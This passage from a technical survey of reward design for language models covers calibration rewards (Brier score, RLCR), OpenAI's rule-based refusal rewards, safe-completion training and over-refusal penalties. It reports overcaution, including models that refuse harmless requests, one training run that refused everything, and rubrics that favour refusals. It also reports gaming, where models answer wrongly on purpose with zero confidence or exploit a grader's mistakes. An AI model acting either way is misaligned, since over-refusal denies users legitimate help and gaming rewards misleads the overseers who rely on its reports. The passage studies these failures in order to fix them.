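This avoids the fading gradient. The gradient on the report is proportional to *p* − *c*, so it shrinks as the report becomes accurate, whether the model is cautious or bold. Because the model always answers, every response also provides new evidence about which questions it can answer correctly.

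But the Brier score alone can reward a model for getting hard questions wrong. An honest report still costs *p*(1 − *p*), which is zero when *p* is zero. A model with a 20% chance of being right can cut its average penalty from 0.16 to nothing by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and reporting zero confidence. The reward therefore needs points for correctness as well. These are the average rewards for honest reports:

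| Chance of being right | Brier score only | Plus 1 point if correct | Plus 2 points if correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.16 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 1.71 |

With the Brier score alone, the average reward falls as the model's chance of answering correctly, *p*, rises from 0 to 0.5. Adding one point for a correct answer makes the average reward *p*², which always rises with *p* but is nearly flat close to zero. Che and colleagues therefore recommend adding more than one point, and they used two.

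Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, tested such rewards on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. With the Brier score alone, accuracy fell to almost zero on all four datasets. They also tested a reward of one point for a correct answer minus twice the Brier penalty, under which deliberate errors score better whenever *p* is below one half. With this reward, accuracy hardly changed on one set of mathematics problems but fell to almost zero on another.

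On factual questions with some of the source passages missing, the doubled penalty reduced accuracy most where the theory predicts. Accuracy fell from 63% to 53% on the easy questions and from 21% to 10% on the hard ones. With equal weights, accuracy stayed close to what training on correctness alone produced. In some runs the model learned to reply "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, so a badly weighted confidence reward can still teach a model to decline everything.

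*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the equally weighted reward from the error penalty it replaces, by averaging error-penalty scores over all thresholds. The test with a random threshold *t*, in which a correct answer earns 1, an abstention *t* and a wrong answer 0, gives the same reward. If the model answers whenever *t* is below its reported confidence *c*, doubling its average score and subtracting 1 gives exactly one point for correctness minus the Brier penalty. Training on the confidence report therefore covers every threshold at once, and the model never has to abstain.

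### Results with RLCR

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had already trained models with this equally weighted reward, in a method they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). Their model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote out its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and a confidence. They trained one version on mathematics problems and another on HotpotQA questions, two thirds of which lacked one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer. For comparison, they trained the same model on correctness alone. The calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy:

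| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy, correctness only → RLCR | Calibration error, correctness only → RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0% → 62.1% | 0.37 → 0.03 |
| HotpotQA | Six other tests | 53.9% → 56.2% | 0.46 → 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 72.9% → 72.7% | 0.26 → 0.10 |
| Mathematics | Five other tests | 52.5% → 50.9% | 0.49 → 0.25 |

The confidence reports became far more accurate, with almost no loss of correct answers. But on unfamiliar tests they were still off by more than 20 percentage points on average, so a confidence threshold of 0.8 might let through answers that are right much less than 80% of the time.

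To decide when to abstain, a model needs confidence scores that separate right answers from wrong ones, and a low calibration error doesn't guarantee this. A model that got 62% of questions right and always reported a confidence of 0.62 would have no calibration error, but its confidence would be the same for right and wrong answers. AUROC is a better measure for this purpose. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. RLCR raised AUROC from 0.50, which is chance level, to 0.69 on HotpotQA and from 0.47 to 0.67 on mathematics. A separate classifier of the same size as the model reached 0.66 on HotpotQA and 0.78 on mathematics, so RLCR missed much of the available information on mathematics.

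Damani and colleagues also trained a model by giving it half a point for abstaining and nothing for a wrong answer. It matched RLCR's accuracy on HotpotQA, but its calibration error was 0.31. This comparison doesn't show which model is better at choosing when to abstain, because during the test the model was instructed never to abstain and was asked for a confidence score, which it hadn't learned to give.

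Other proper scoring rules can be riskier than the Brier score. The logarithmic score has no limit on its penalty, so no fixed number of points for correctness can always outweigh it. Damani and colleagues tested it in a guessing game in which the model saw up to five draws from five options and predicted the next one. The model learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time and got nothing right, while the version trained with the Brier score got 34% right. On HotpotQA, the logarithmic version lost only 2.6 points of accuracy, so a model doesn't always learn to give wrong answers with zero confidence.

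GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which RLCR's training left out, also distorts confidence reports. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) shows that the division pushes predicted probabilities toward overconfidence when outcomes are partly random. *AlphaBet* (2026), on an agent that forecasts events, finds that the division can distort probabilities in other directions too, and the agent's developers removed it.

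Che and colleagues tested confidence reports using the same kind of mixture that had caused the collapse. The share of easy questions with a confidence above the threshold rose from 47% to about 80% in the smaller model and reached 98% in the larger one. The smaller model's reports remained weak, since its Brier score improved only from 0.27 to 0.22 and always reporting 0.5 would have scored 0.25. The researchers read the confidence from the model's internal activations with a small added component, so their runs don't test confidence that a model states in words.

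### What a stated confidence measures

Stated confidence may be a poor guide to correctness unless training ties the two together. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had eight existing models answer questions and rate their confidence. In a second stage, which the models didn't know about in advance, each saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to a user or say "I don't know". Across 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and rating format, stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an average gap in AUROC of 0.16. The probabilities the models assigned to their answer tokens showed no such gap.

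Even if stated confidence were an honest but noisy estimate of correctness, it would predict abstention better than it predicts correctness in a model that abstains whenever its confidence is low. To check for this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that the token probabilities could account for. In the four models that didn't reason before answering, the remainder still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but it predicted correctness no better than chance, with a median of 0.49.

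A threshold on such a report would largely reproduce the model's existing tendency to abstain, including any over-abstention. RLCR's reward works against this because it compares each report with whether the answer was right. But Kumaran didn't study models trained that way, and with RLCR's AUROC just under 0.7, the same problem could remain. Developers who use confidence reports should therefore check how well the reports separate right answers from wrong ones.

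Directly training a model to abstain remains a serious alternative to RLCR if the method avoids GRPO's distortion. He et al. compared their models with RLCR at thresholds *t* from 0 to 0.9, scoring a correct answer 1 − *t*, a wrong one −*t* and an abstention 0. RLCR had the higher average score with 4 billion parameters (0.235 versus 0.214), but the direct method had the higher average with 30 billion (0.261 versus 0.236).

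A model trained to abstain directly also allowed finer control, responding to changes of 0.01 in the stated threshold, while the RLCR models reported confidence only in steps of 0.1. But it needs a threshold in every prompt. With RLCR, the operator has to apply the threshold afterward, and if nobody does, users receive every guess along with its confidence score.

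## Rule-based rewards for when and how to refuse

The same refusal can be right for one request and wrong for another, so a reward for harm refusals has to take account of the request. It can also teach a model how to word a refusal. OpenAI began scoring refusals this way with GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early version of the model that wouldn't tell a user where to find cheap cigarettes because it classed them as a harmful product. The company wrote that refusals like this can arise when the people who rate responses have vague instructions.

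OpenAI's remedy was an extra reward based on grading by GPT-4 itself. GPT-4 used a written rubric to sort each response into one of four classes: a refusal in the desired style, an evasive or rambling refusal, a response with disallowed content, or a safe answer. Training rewarded the model for refusing harmful prompts and for not refusing prompts known to be safe. After training, GPT-4 answered requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5, although the two models differed in many other ways. OpenAI has used rewards of this kind in its safety training ever since, according to its *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*. The 2024 paper by Mu and colleagues describes the developed method and tests it against alternatives.

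### From yes-or-no questions to a ranking

The method starts from the developer's written policies, which assign each kind of request one of three response types:

- **Hard refusal**, for requests such as instructions for a violent crime. The ideal response is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help.
- **Soft refusal**, for users who talk about harming themselves. The ideal response acknowledges how the user feels and encourages them to seek help, but gives no methods.
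- **Comply**, for harmless requests, including those near the border, such as classifying a hateful text or summarizing a historical event.

Language models make many mistakes when they apply a long policy all at once, but they are better at answering one narrow question. Mu and colleagues therefore split the policy into 21 propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about a response. Examples are that it contains a short apology, that it states an inability to comply, that it judges the user, and that it answers at least part of the request. Rules then rank the combinations. A simplified version looks like this:

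| Rank | Hard-refusal prompt | Comply prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Refuses without judging the user | Complies and is fully helpful |
| Less good | Refuses but judges the user | Complies but is not fully helpful |
| Unacceptable | Complies | Doesn't comply |

(The table on OpenAI's web page prints the comply rules under the heading "Soft refusals".)

The full scheme has five classes, and in one experiment the researchers gave each class a fixed number of points: 1 for an ideal response, ⅓ for one with minor flaws of style, −⅓ for an unacceptable or illogical one, and −1 for disallowed content. Two of their sample prompts then work out as follows:

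| Prompt | Response | Class | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best strategy for stealing a base in baseball | Useful advice | Ideal | 1 |
| | A polite refusal | Unacceptable | −⅓ |
| How to create a bomb | A short apology and refusal | Ideal | 1 |
| | A refusal that lectures the user | Unacceptable | −⅓ |
| | Instructions | Disallowed content | −1 |

These points imply a threshold for refusing, much as the error penalty implies one for abstaining. Refusing a harmless prompt scores 4/3 of a point less than answering it well, and answering a harmful one scores 2 points less than refusing it well. If a model estimates a probability *q* that a prompt is harmful, refusing has the higher expected score when 2*q* > (4/3)(1 − *q*), or *q* > 0.4. Under a reward that checks only for harm, the threshold is zero.

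The rules for hard refusals also penalize anything beyond a brief refusal, so a model that declines and then offers a safe alternative scores lower than one that only declines. OpenAI's later safe-completion training instead rewards such partial help.

### How the ranking becomes a reward

To score a response, a grader reads it together with the prompt and a question about one proposition, and answers yes or no. The probability that the grader assigns to "yes" serves as an estimate that the proposition is true. Multiplying the estimates that define a class, and scaling the results so that the five classes add up to 1, gives a probability for each class. Depending on the response type, this produces between 18 and 23 numbers, or features, φ₁ to φ_N. The total reward for a response *c* to a prompt *p* is

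$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c) = R_{\text{rm}}(p,c) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

where *R*_rm is the score from an ordinary reward model trained only on comparisons of helpfulness, and the weights *w* determine how much each feature counts.

Mu and colleagues fitted the weights to synthetic comparisons. For each hard-refusal prompt, a language model wrote one perfect refusal, two flawed ones and one response with disallowed content. The fitting program then minimized a hinge loss over all pairs in which the policy ranks response *c*_a above response *c*_b:

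$$\mathcal{L}(w) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,\,c_a,\,c_b)\in D} \max\bigl(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(p,c_b) - R_{\text{tot}}(p,c_a)\bigr)$$

*D* is the set of pairs. A pair adds nothing to the loss once the better response leads by at least one point. For example, if the helpfulness model gives bomb instructions a 3 and a polite refusal a 1, the fixed points above bring both totals to 2, and the pair adds a loss of 1. Multiplying the rule points by 1.5 brings the refusal to 2.5 and the instructions to 1.5, which removes the loss. Fitting gives the rules just enough weight to outweigh the helpfulness score where the two disagree, while the helpfulness score still determines which of two good answers ranks higher.

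Fixed points generally produced more over-refusal than fitted weights. Fitting the weights takes a few minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per response type are enough. The method needed human labels for only 518 responses, which the researchers used to refine the grader's questions. For the human-feedback version they built for comparison, annotators rated four responses to each of several thousand prompts.

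### Results against human feedback

The main experiment compared three versions of a model about the size of GPT-4. One learned only from data on helpfulness, another also from the annotators' safety ratings, and the third from helpfulness data and the rules. All three used PPO. Members of the research team then judged the responses without knowing which model had written them. By their own labels, 283 of the prompts called for compliance and 70 for a hard refusal. An automated test with 1,338 other prompts gave similar results:

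| Training | Safe responses, human evaluation | Harmless requests not refused, human evaluation | Safe responses, automated | Harmless requests not refused, automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 87.0% | 97.8% |
| Human safety data | 100% | 84.7% | 99.0% | 84.4% |
| Rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 94.0% | 95.0% |

The automated test used the same propositions as the training reward, so it could overstate how well the rules work. But on 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, a separate safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, rated 95.2% of the rule-trained model's responses safe, compared with 85.7% for a model trained only for helpfulness and 98.8% for one trained with human safety data.

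Mu and colleagues combine the two human-evaluation percentages into an F1 score, which is their harmonic mean. The score is 97.1 for the rules, 95.8 for helpfulness training and 91.7 for human safety data. F1 treats unsafe responses and over-refusals as equally bad, which few developers would accept. Compared with the rules, human safety data produced 12.3 points more over-refusal and 2.7 points fewer unsafe responses. If harmful and harmless requests were equally common, the human-data model would be the better choice for anyone who considers an unsafe response more than about 4.5 times as bad as an over-refusal. Harmless requests are far more common in ordinary use, which strengthens the case for the rules.

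Adding the rules to a reward model that was already too cautious, one trained on human safety data, also reduced over-refusal in a smaller model by 16 points. Omitting supervised training on ideal responses increased over-refusal, and excluding the helpfulness score on safety prompts increased it slightly.

The propositions about wording also had an effect. When a user asked for a way to commit suicide, the model trained for helpfulness gave a US hotline number, which is of little use to people in other countries. Some annotators had preferred such responses. The model trained on human safety data expressed sympathy but didn't suggest professional help. The rule-trained model declined the request and suggested professional help.

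### The run that refused everything

The human-data model in these comparisons was a second attempt. The first had a perfect safety score but refused every harmless prompt in the test set.

The cause was the annotators' comparison data. Mu and colleagues had asked for varied responses to each prompt, but hadn't specified how many harmless prompts needed a refusal as one of the responses. Only about a third had one. As a result, the data contained three times as many refusals marked as good as refusals marked as bad. With too few examples of bad refusals, the reward model gave refusals of harmless prompts almost the same score as helpful answers. Reinforcement learning then pushed the language model toward refusing, although safety comparisons made up only 1% of the reward model's data.

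To fix this, the researchers replaced one of the weaker responses to each harmless prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50. The retrained model refused 15% of harmless requests in the human evaluation. With rule-based rewards, no reward model has to learn from examples that such refusals are bad, because the rules directly give a low score to any refusal of a comply prompt during training.

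This protection works only if the prompt has the right label. Mu and colleagues used an automated moderation model to decide which type of response each prompt should get. Human annotators agreed with 85% of its comply labels and 90% of its hard-refusal labels. So on about one in ten prompts labeled for hard refusal, the model was rewarded for a flat refusal when the annotators wanted an answer or a gentler refusal, and grading the responses more accurately can't correct that error.

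### Grader size and the mix of prompts

A weak grader mainly causes over-refusal. Mu and colleagues tried graders of four sizes and measured how often the resulting reward ranked a flawed response above the ideal one:

| Grader | Propositions judged correctly | Ranking errors, hard-refusal prompts | Ranking errors, comply prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 43.8% | 5.2% | 32.7% |
| Small | 68.1% | 0.9% | 17.3% |
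| Medium | 74.8% | 0.6% | 5.4% |
| Large | 93.6% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

Even the extra-small grader usually ranked refusals of harmful prompts correctly, but it got almost a third of the comparisons on harmless prompts wrong. Models trained with the smaller graders were about as safe as the others but over-refused more. A grader's average accuracy can also hide a serious weakness. The medium grader was right only 29% of the time about whether a response stated an inability to comply, while the small one was right 94% of the time.

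Refusal style didn't improve steadily with grader size. With the smallest graders, the model mostly learned to refuse, in good style. With somewhat larger graders, it refused less often, but its style got worse. Only the largest grader produced both good style and little over-refusal.

The mix of training prompts also matters. The main runs used equal numbers of hard-refusal and comply prompts. Raising the share of hard-refusal prompts made the model safer but increased over-refusal. Soft refusals were initially poor because there were only about a quarter as many soft-refusal prompts as comply prompts. Adding enough soft-refusal prompts to match improved the style of soft refusals without harming the other results.

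### Points for safety and compliance

Later work often reduces the rules to a few points. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, trained models that can look up safety rules in a document while they reason. The document contains 107 rules, and the model decides for itself when to consult it. The researchers first fine-tuned three Qwen3 models on examples from a larger model and then applied reinforcement learning. Apart from penalties for faulty formatting and for lookups that were faulty or invented, the reward was:

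| Prompt | Safe answer | Refusal | Unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Harmless but suspicious-looking | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

On a suspicious-looking prompt, a safe response earns 0.5 and compliance earns a separate 1, so by the formula even an answer that the grader marks unsafe scores higher than a refusal. Refusing a harmless prompt lowers the reward by 1 and answering a harmful one unsafely lowers it by 1.5, so refusing again has the higher expected reward when the prompt is more than 40% likely to be harmful.

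The group of eight responses that a safety-only reward pushed toward refusal contained four refusals, three safe answers and one unsafe answer. On a harmless prompt, the new points give each refusal an advantage of −0.94 instead of +0.38, and each safe answer gets +1.21. The training set also contained 2,500 harmless prompts and only 923 harmful ones, so refusing everything would have received a lower average reward than answering everything.

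Wang and colleagues tested over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of suspicious-looking prompts, and on four other tests. Each cell shows the original model, the model after fine-tuning on examples, and the model after reinforcement learning:

| Model | Safe responses | Over-refusal, OR-Bench-Hard | Over-refusal, average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65.7% → 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.8% → 47.2% → 6.0% | 2.6% → 8.6% → 6.0% |
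| Qwen3-8B | 68.9% → 97.2% → 99.0% | 15.1% → 43.8% → 5.2% | 2.6% → 7.8% → 4.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 73.8% → 97.6% → 98.6% | 15.6% → 48.6% → 7.3% | 3.5% → 9.1% → 5.5% |

Fine-tuning made the models safe but overcautious, and the reward removed much of that caution without making them less safe. The improvement was largest on OR-Bench-Hard, which comes from the same collection as the harmless training prompts. On the other four tests, the finished models still refused more harmless requests than the original models did. Versions of Qwen3Guard supplied the training rewards and the test labels, so responses that exploited the grader's mistakes would have scored well in both training and testing.

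The reward was not enough on its own. Without fine-tuning on examples or rule lookup, models trained with reinforcement learning scored more than ten points lower on safety. They may have resisted some attacks so rarely that there were few safe responses to reinforce.

Another experiment shows how GRPO can magnify a small penalty. The models tended to consult the rules more often than necessary, so Wang and colleagues subtracted 0.1 points for each consultation on a harmless prompt. Within 50 training steps, the model had stopped consulting the rules on such prompts. GRPO's division by the standard deviation could explain this. In a group of eight safe and compliant responses, half of which consult the rules, it turns the 0.1-point difference into an advantage of −1 for the responses that consult the rules and +1 for the others. Wang and colleagues got a more moderate rate of consultation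 by giving more weight to the rarer choice in each group.

### Rewarding the judgment that a prompt is harmless

Reasoning models write out their thoughts before answering, so a reward can also score how they arrive at a refusal. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, first trained such models to identify the harmful intent in a request. This made them very safe, but they also saw harm where there was none. The researchers therefore added harmless prompts with a reward of their own:

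$$R_{or} = R_{sr} + \gamma_1 R_c + \gamma_2 R_u$$

*R*_sr rewards reasoning that finds the prompt harmless and goes on to the task, *R*_c rewards a final answer consistent with that reasoning, and *R*_u rewards a useful answer. Each ranges from 0 to 1, and both weights were 1 by default. GPT-4o did the grading. These are the results for a model with 7 billion parameters:

| Training | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, OKTest | Over-refusal, FalseReject | Safe responses |
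|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3% | 3% | 8% | 51.7% |
| Without the reward for harmless prompts | 42% | 36% | 65% | 99.0% |
| With it | 10% | 18% | 39% | 96.1% |

Adding this reward cut average over-refusal from 47.7% to 22.3% and lowered safety by about three points. That is a good trade for most purposes, but the model still refused 39% of the FalseReject test prompts, even though its harmless training prompts came from the same collection. The scores in Sun and colleagues' main safety comparison match those of the version without this reward, which refuses nearly half of harmless requests. For readers who want both low over-refusal and high safety, the relevant safety score is the lower one, 96.1%, from the version with the reward.

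The grading instructions may partly explain why over-refusal remained high. The rubric for over-refusal awards 0.2 points for each of five things: recognizing the user's good intentions, separating the safe parts of the request from the risky ones, offering a safe way to reach the goal, explaining why the risky parts can't be answered, and containing nothing harmful. Two of these apply only if the request has a risky part. If the rubric is read literally, a direct answer to an entirely harmless question could score only 0.6, while a refusal that explains the supposed risks could score 0.4. Sun and colleagues found 90% to 94% agreement between GPT-4o's scores and human ones. This suggests that GPT-4o applies the instructions accurately, but it doesn't test whether the instructions reward the right thing.

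### Answers that comply but aren't true

A model can satisfy a rule about compliance by making something up. Sun and colleagues describe *R*_u as a reward for correct and helpful answers, but none of the five criteria in the over-refusal rubric covers factual accuracy. Wang and colleagues award the compliance point as long as the model doesn't refuse. A safe but invented answer to a harmless question therefore earns the full 1.5 points, while an honest "I don't know" could earn 0.5 if the grader mistakes it for a refusal.

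Mu and colleagues do include accuracy, since their proposition about full compliance requires a complete and accurate response. But the grader has no reference answer, so it can recognize errors only from what it learned in training. Even the large grader judged this proposition correctly only 82.9% of the time, its lowest score on any of the 21 propositions, compared with 98.3% for whether a response stated an inability to comply. The reward can therefore penalize a refusal much more reliably than a false answer.

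The helpfulness score may penalize some false answers. The rule-trained model did about as well as the others on general tests of knowledge and reasoning, but accuracy on those tests doesn't show whether it confabulated more.

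## Penalties for refusing and rewards for safe help

OpenAI's rule-based rewards score a refusal according to the kind of prompt it answers. A simpler scheme gives every refusal a low score, whatever the prompt. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* compares such a scheme with the reward for safety alone. The Qwen team trained Qwen3-4B, a small model that can either think before answering or answer at once. The safety-only reward is 1 if the reasoning *t* and the final answer *y* are both safe, and 0 otherwise. The alternative, which the team calls the hybrid reward, starts from a helpfulness score *H*, supplied by a reward model called WorldPM:

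$$r = \begin{cases} \min(-10,\ H) & \text{if } t \text{ or } y \text{ is unsafe} \\ \min(-5,\ H) & \text{if } y \text{ is a refusal} \\ H & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An unsafe response can't score above −10, and a refusal can't score above −5, however helpful WorldPM rates them. Qwen3Guard decided which responses were unsafe and which were refusals. For testing, the team used two other graders, Qwen3-235B and WildGuard, so that a model couldn't score well just by exploiting Qwen3Guard's mistakes. Arena-Hard in the table is a test of general helpfulness, and AIME is a mathematics competition:

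| Mode | Reward | Safe (Qwen3-235B) | Safe (WildGuard) | Refused | Arena-Hard wins | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-thinking | Untrained | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% | 9.5% | 19.1% |
| | Safety only | 99.7% | 100% | 96.6% | 8.5% | 19.5% |
| | Hybrid | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% | 10.7% | 18.2% |
| Thinking | Untrained | 43.8% | 59.0% | 6.5% | 13.7% | 65.6% |
| | Safety only | 99.7% | 100% | 95.2% | 11.7% | 66.3% |
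| | Hybrid | 83.4% | 97.4% | 6.2% | 16.6% | 63.5% |

The safety-only model refused nearly everything in the safety test, yet it solved as many mathematics problems as before. Its refusals seem to have spread to risky-looking prompts but not to ordinary ones. The hybrid reward removed most of the refusals but made unsafe responses more common, and the size of that increase depends heavily on the judge. In non-thinking mode, unsafe responses rose from 0.3% to 13.5% with Qwen3-235B as the judge, but only from 0% to 1.9% with WildGuard.

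Part of that drawback may come from how the formulas treat Qwen3Guard's third label, "controversial", which covers content whose harmfulness depends on the context. The safety-only reward gives controversial responses nothing. The hybrid formula refers only to "unsafe" responses and doesn't define whether controversial ones count. If they don't, a controversial response could receive its full helpfulness score.

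### Which refusals the penalty reduced

All the training prompts came from the harmful part of WildJailbreak, a collection of attempts to get around a model's safety training and harmless prompts that resemble them. Unless some prompts were mislabeled, the −5 cap penalized only refusals of harmful requests, so it could reduce over-refusal only as a side effect.

The published results don't show how far over-refusal fell, because the Qwen team gives a single refusal rate and the test set mixed 2,000 harmful prompts with 210 harmless ones. If that rate covers the whole set, the safety-only model refused about 2,135 prompts in non-thinking mode. At most 2,000 of those were harmful, so it refused at least 135 of the harmless prompts, or 64%. The hybrid model refused about 117 prompts in total, so its over-refusal rate was lower, but it could have been anywhere between 0% and 56%.

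By the same figures, at most 6% of the harmful prompts were refused, and at least 92% received a response that WildGuard classified as neither unsafe nor a refusal. Such a response might explain a legal way to reach the user's goal or vaguely avoid the question, and the scores don't distinguish between the two.

### Adding up the parts

Instead of capping a helpfulness score, a designer can add points for safety and subtract points for over-refusal. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) does this for SAFE-PRO, a method for models that handle images as well as text and can ask the user a clarifying question before answering:

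$$R = w_s S + w_h H - w_o O + w_e E$$

*S* is 1 if the final answer is safe, *H* measures helpfulness from 0 to 1, *O* is 1 if the model refused a harmless prompt, and *E* is higher when the model asks fewer questions. The weights *w* set how much each part counts. Unlike the Qwen team's cap, the penalty *O* applies only to over-refusals.

Suppose that a prompt has a probability *q* of being harmful and that answering it would be unsafe if it is. Leaving out *H* and *E*, refusing gains *w*ₛ when the prompt is harmful and loses *w*ₒ when it isn't. Refusing therefore has the higher expected score when

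$$q > \frac{w_o}{w_s + w_o}$$

With equal weights, the model should refuse any request that is more than 50% likely to be harmful. If safety counts four times as much as over-refusal, the threshold drops to 20%. In early experiments with roughly equal weights, the model swung between over-refusal and unsafe compliance. The researchers concluded that the safety weight, *w*ₛ, had to be much larger than the over-refusal weight, *w*ₒ. They also kept the efficiency weight, *w*ₑ, small because an efficiency term borrowed from earlier methods had discouraged the model from asking clarifying questions about risky requests. Such questions are often the best way to avoid both errors.

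In a summed reward, enough helpfulness can make up for a violation. Mu and colleagues fitted their rule weights to prevent this, but a reward model's helpfulness scores have no fixed upper limit, so a new kind of response might still score high enough to outweigh the penalty. A cap rules this out, but it usually gives a small slip the same −10 as complete instructions for building a weapon, so training doesn't favor the lesser harm.

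### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI's safe-completion training, introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, multiplies the two scores. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain why the company moved away from training models simply to comply or refuse. They asked o3, an earlier OpenAI model, about the circuit needed to ignite a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, using two versions of the same question, one worded slightly more suspiciously. The model refused the more suspicious version and answered the other with exact specifications.

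Safe-completion training judges the model's response instead of the user's request. Under OpenAI's revised policy on wrongdoing, the test is whether a response would make a harmful act materially easier. For instance, the model may answer a question about how car thieves work with a broad overview of well-known methods, but not with detailed instructions. If a user announces a plan to blow up a building, the model should refuse even a general question.

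The model first learns from examples to choose among a direct answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

$$r = h \cdot s$$

The safety score *s* is 1 for a response that follows the policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for a mild one. The helpfulness score *h*, also between 0 and 1, can be high if the response does what the user asked or serves the user's underlying goals in another way. Unlike OpenAI's earlier rules, this reward can therefore credit a refusal for offering useful alternatives.

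With invented scores, four responses to a risky request might compare like this:

| Response | Helpfulness *h* | Safety *s* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Full unsafe answer | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mildly unsafe answer | 0.9 | 0.7 | **0.63** |

The full unsafe answer earns nothing, but the mildly unsafe one scores highest, as it would with any safety score above 0.67. That threshold is the helpfulness of the best safe response (0.6) divided by that of the mildly unsafe answer (0.9). If the only safe response were a bare refusal, a safety score of 0.12 would be enough. A designer can prevent this by giving mild violations a low safety score or by making sure the model can offer good safe alternatives.

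Giving credit for refusals that offer safe alternatives also discourages the model from risking an unsafe answer. Suppose the grader would give a full answer 1 if it judged the answer perfectly safe and 0 if it judged it severely unsafe. If a bare refusal earns 0.1, answering has the higher expected reward when the chance of a safe judgment is above 10%. If a refusal with alternatives earns 0.6, that chance has to be above 60%. However, the same credit could encourage over-refusal if the grader also gave 0.6 to a polite refusal of a harmless request.

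### Results with safe-completions

Yuan and colleagues made two comparisons. In the controlled one, they trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. The other compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many ways. A reasoning model graded four responses to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, and people compared responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior:

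| Human ratings | Safe, refusal training | Safe, safe-completions | More helpful, refusal training | More helpful, safe-completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair | 87% | 90% | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | 85% | 90% | 32% | 56% |

(The remaining helpfulness comparisons were ties.)

Reviewers also gave the lowest safety rating a third less often in the controlled pair and half as often in the other. They hadn't seen OpenAI's policy, so their ratings test more than whether the model learned the policy it was trained on.

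The automated grading gave similar results. In the controlled pair, safe-completions improved safety on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and left it about the same on other prompts. The average helpfulness of safe responses rose slightly on harmless and dual-use prompts and by more than one point out of four on malicious ones. The gain on malicious prompts partly reflects the scale, which gives a bare refusal 1 point, general safety advice 2 and concrete alternatives 3. A model that learned to add alternatives to its refusals would gain up to two points without answering any more requests.

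In one category, malicious requests about illicit behavior, the controlled safe-completion model was slightly less safe than its counterpart. Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably mild. One would expect this pattern from a multiplicative reward that gives partial credit for mild violations.

The clearest evidence on severity comes from 620 prompts related to biological risks. Graders rated the potential harm moderate or high in 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models in the controlled comparison were equally safe on these prompts, but the safe-completion model's safe responses scored about half a point higher on helpfulness.

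Because GPT-5 is also a more capable model, only the controlled comparison isolates the effect of the reward. The *Beam Model Technical Report* suggests that capability can matter a lot. It describes training a model for safety on a mix of harmless, borderline and harmful prompts, then repeating the training with the same data and method on a model five times as large. Over-refusal fell by 48.7% in relative terms, but the larger model was also slightly worse at declining harmful requests, with its pass rate on them falling by 3.1%.

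OpenAI has kept at least the outline of this approach. Its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) describes the safety methods for GPT-5.2 as largely the same as for GPT-5. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, each include a section headed "Safe Completions", and both have a part on models acting as agents. The heading alone doesn't establish that OpenAI still multiplies the same two scores. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones.

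The main metric for disallowed content in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) is the share of responses that don't break policy, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. The metric can also penalize legitimate help. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on hateful content, down from 0.943 for GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that the low score came from requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. A grader that marked those translations as violations during training would have taught the model to refuse them.

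### Separate rewards for harmful and harmless prompts

A designer can avoid weighing safety against helpfulness in a single score by using a different reward for each kind of prompt. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, do this in a method called TARS (Training Adaptive Reasoners for Safety):

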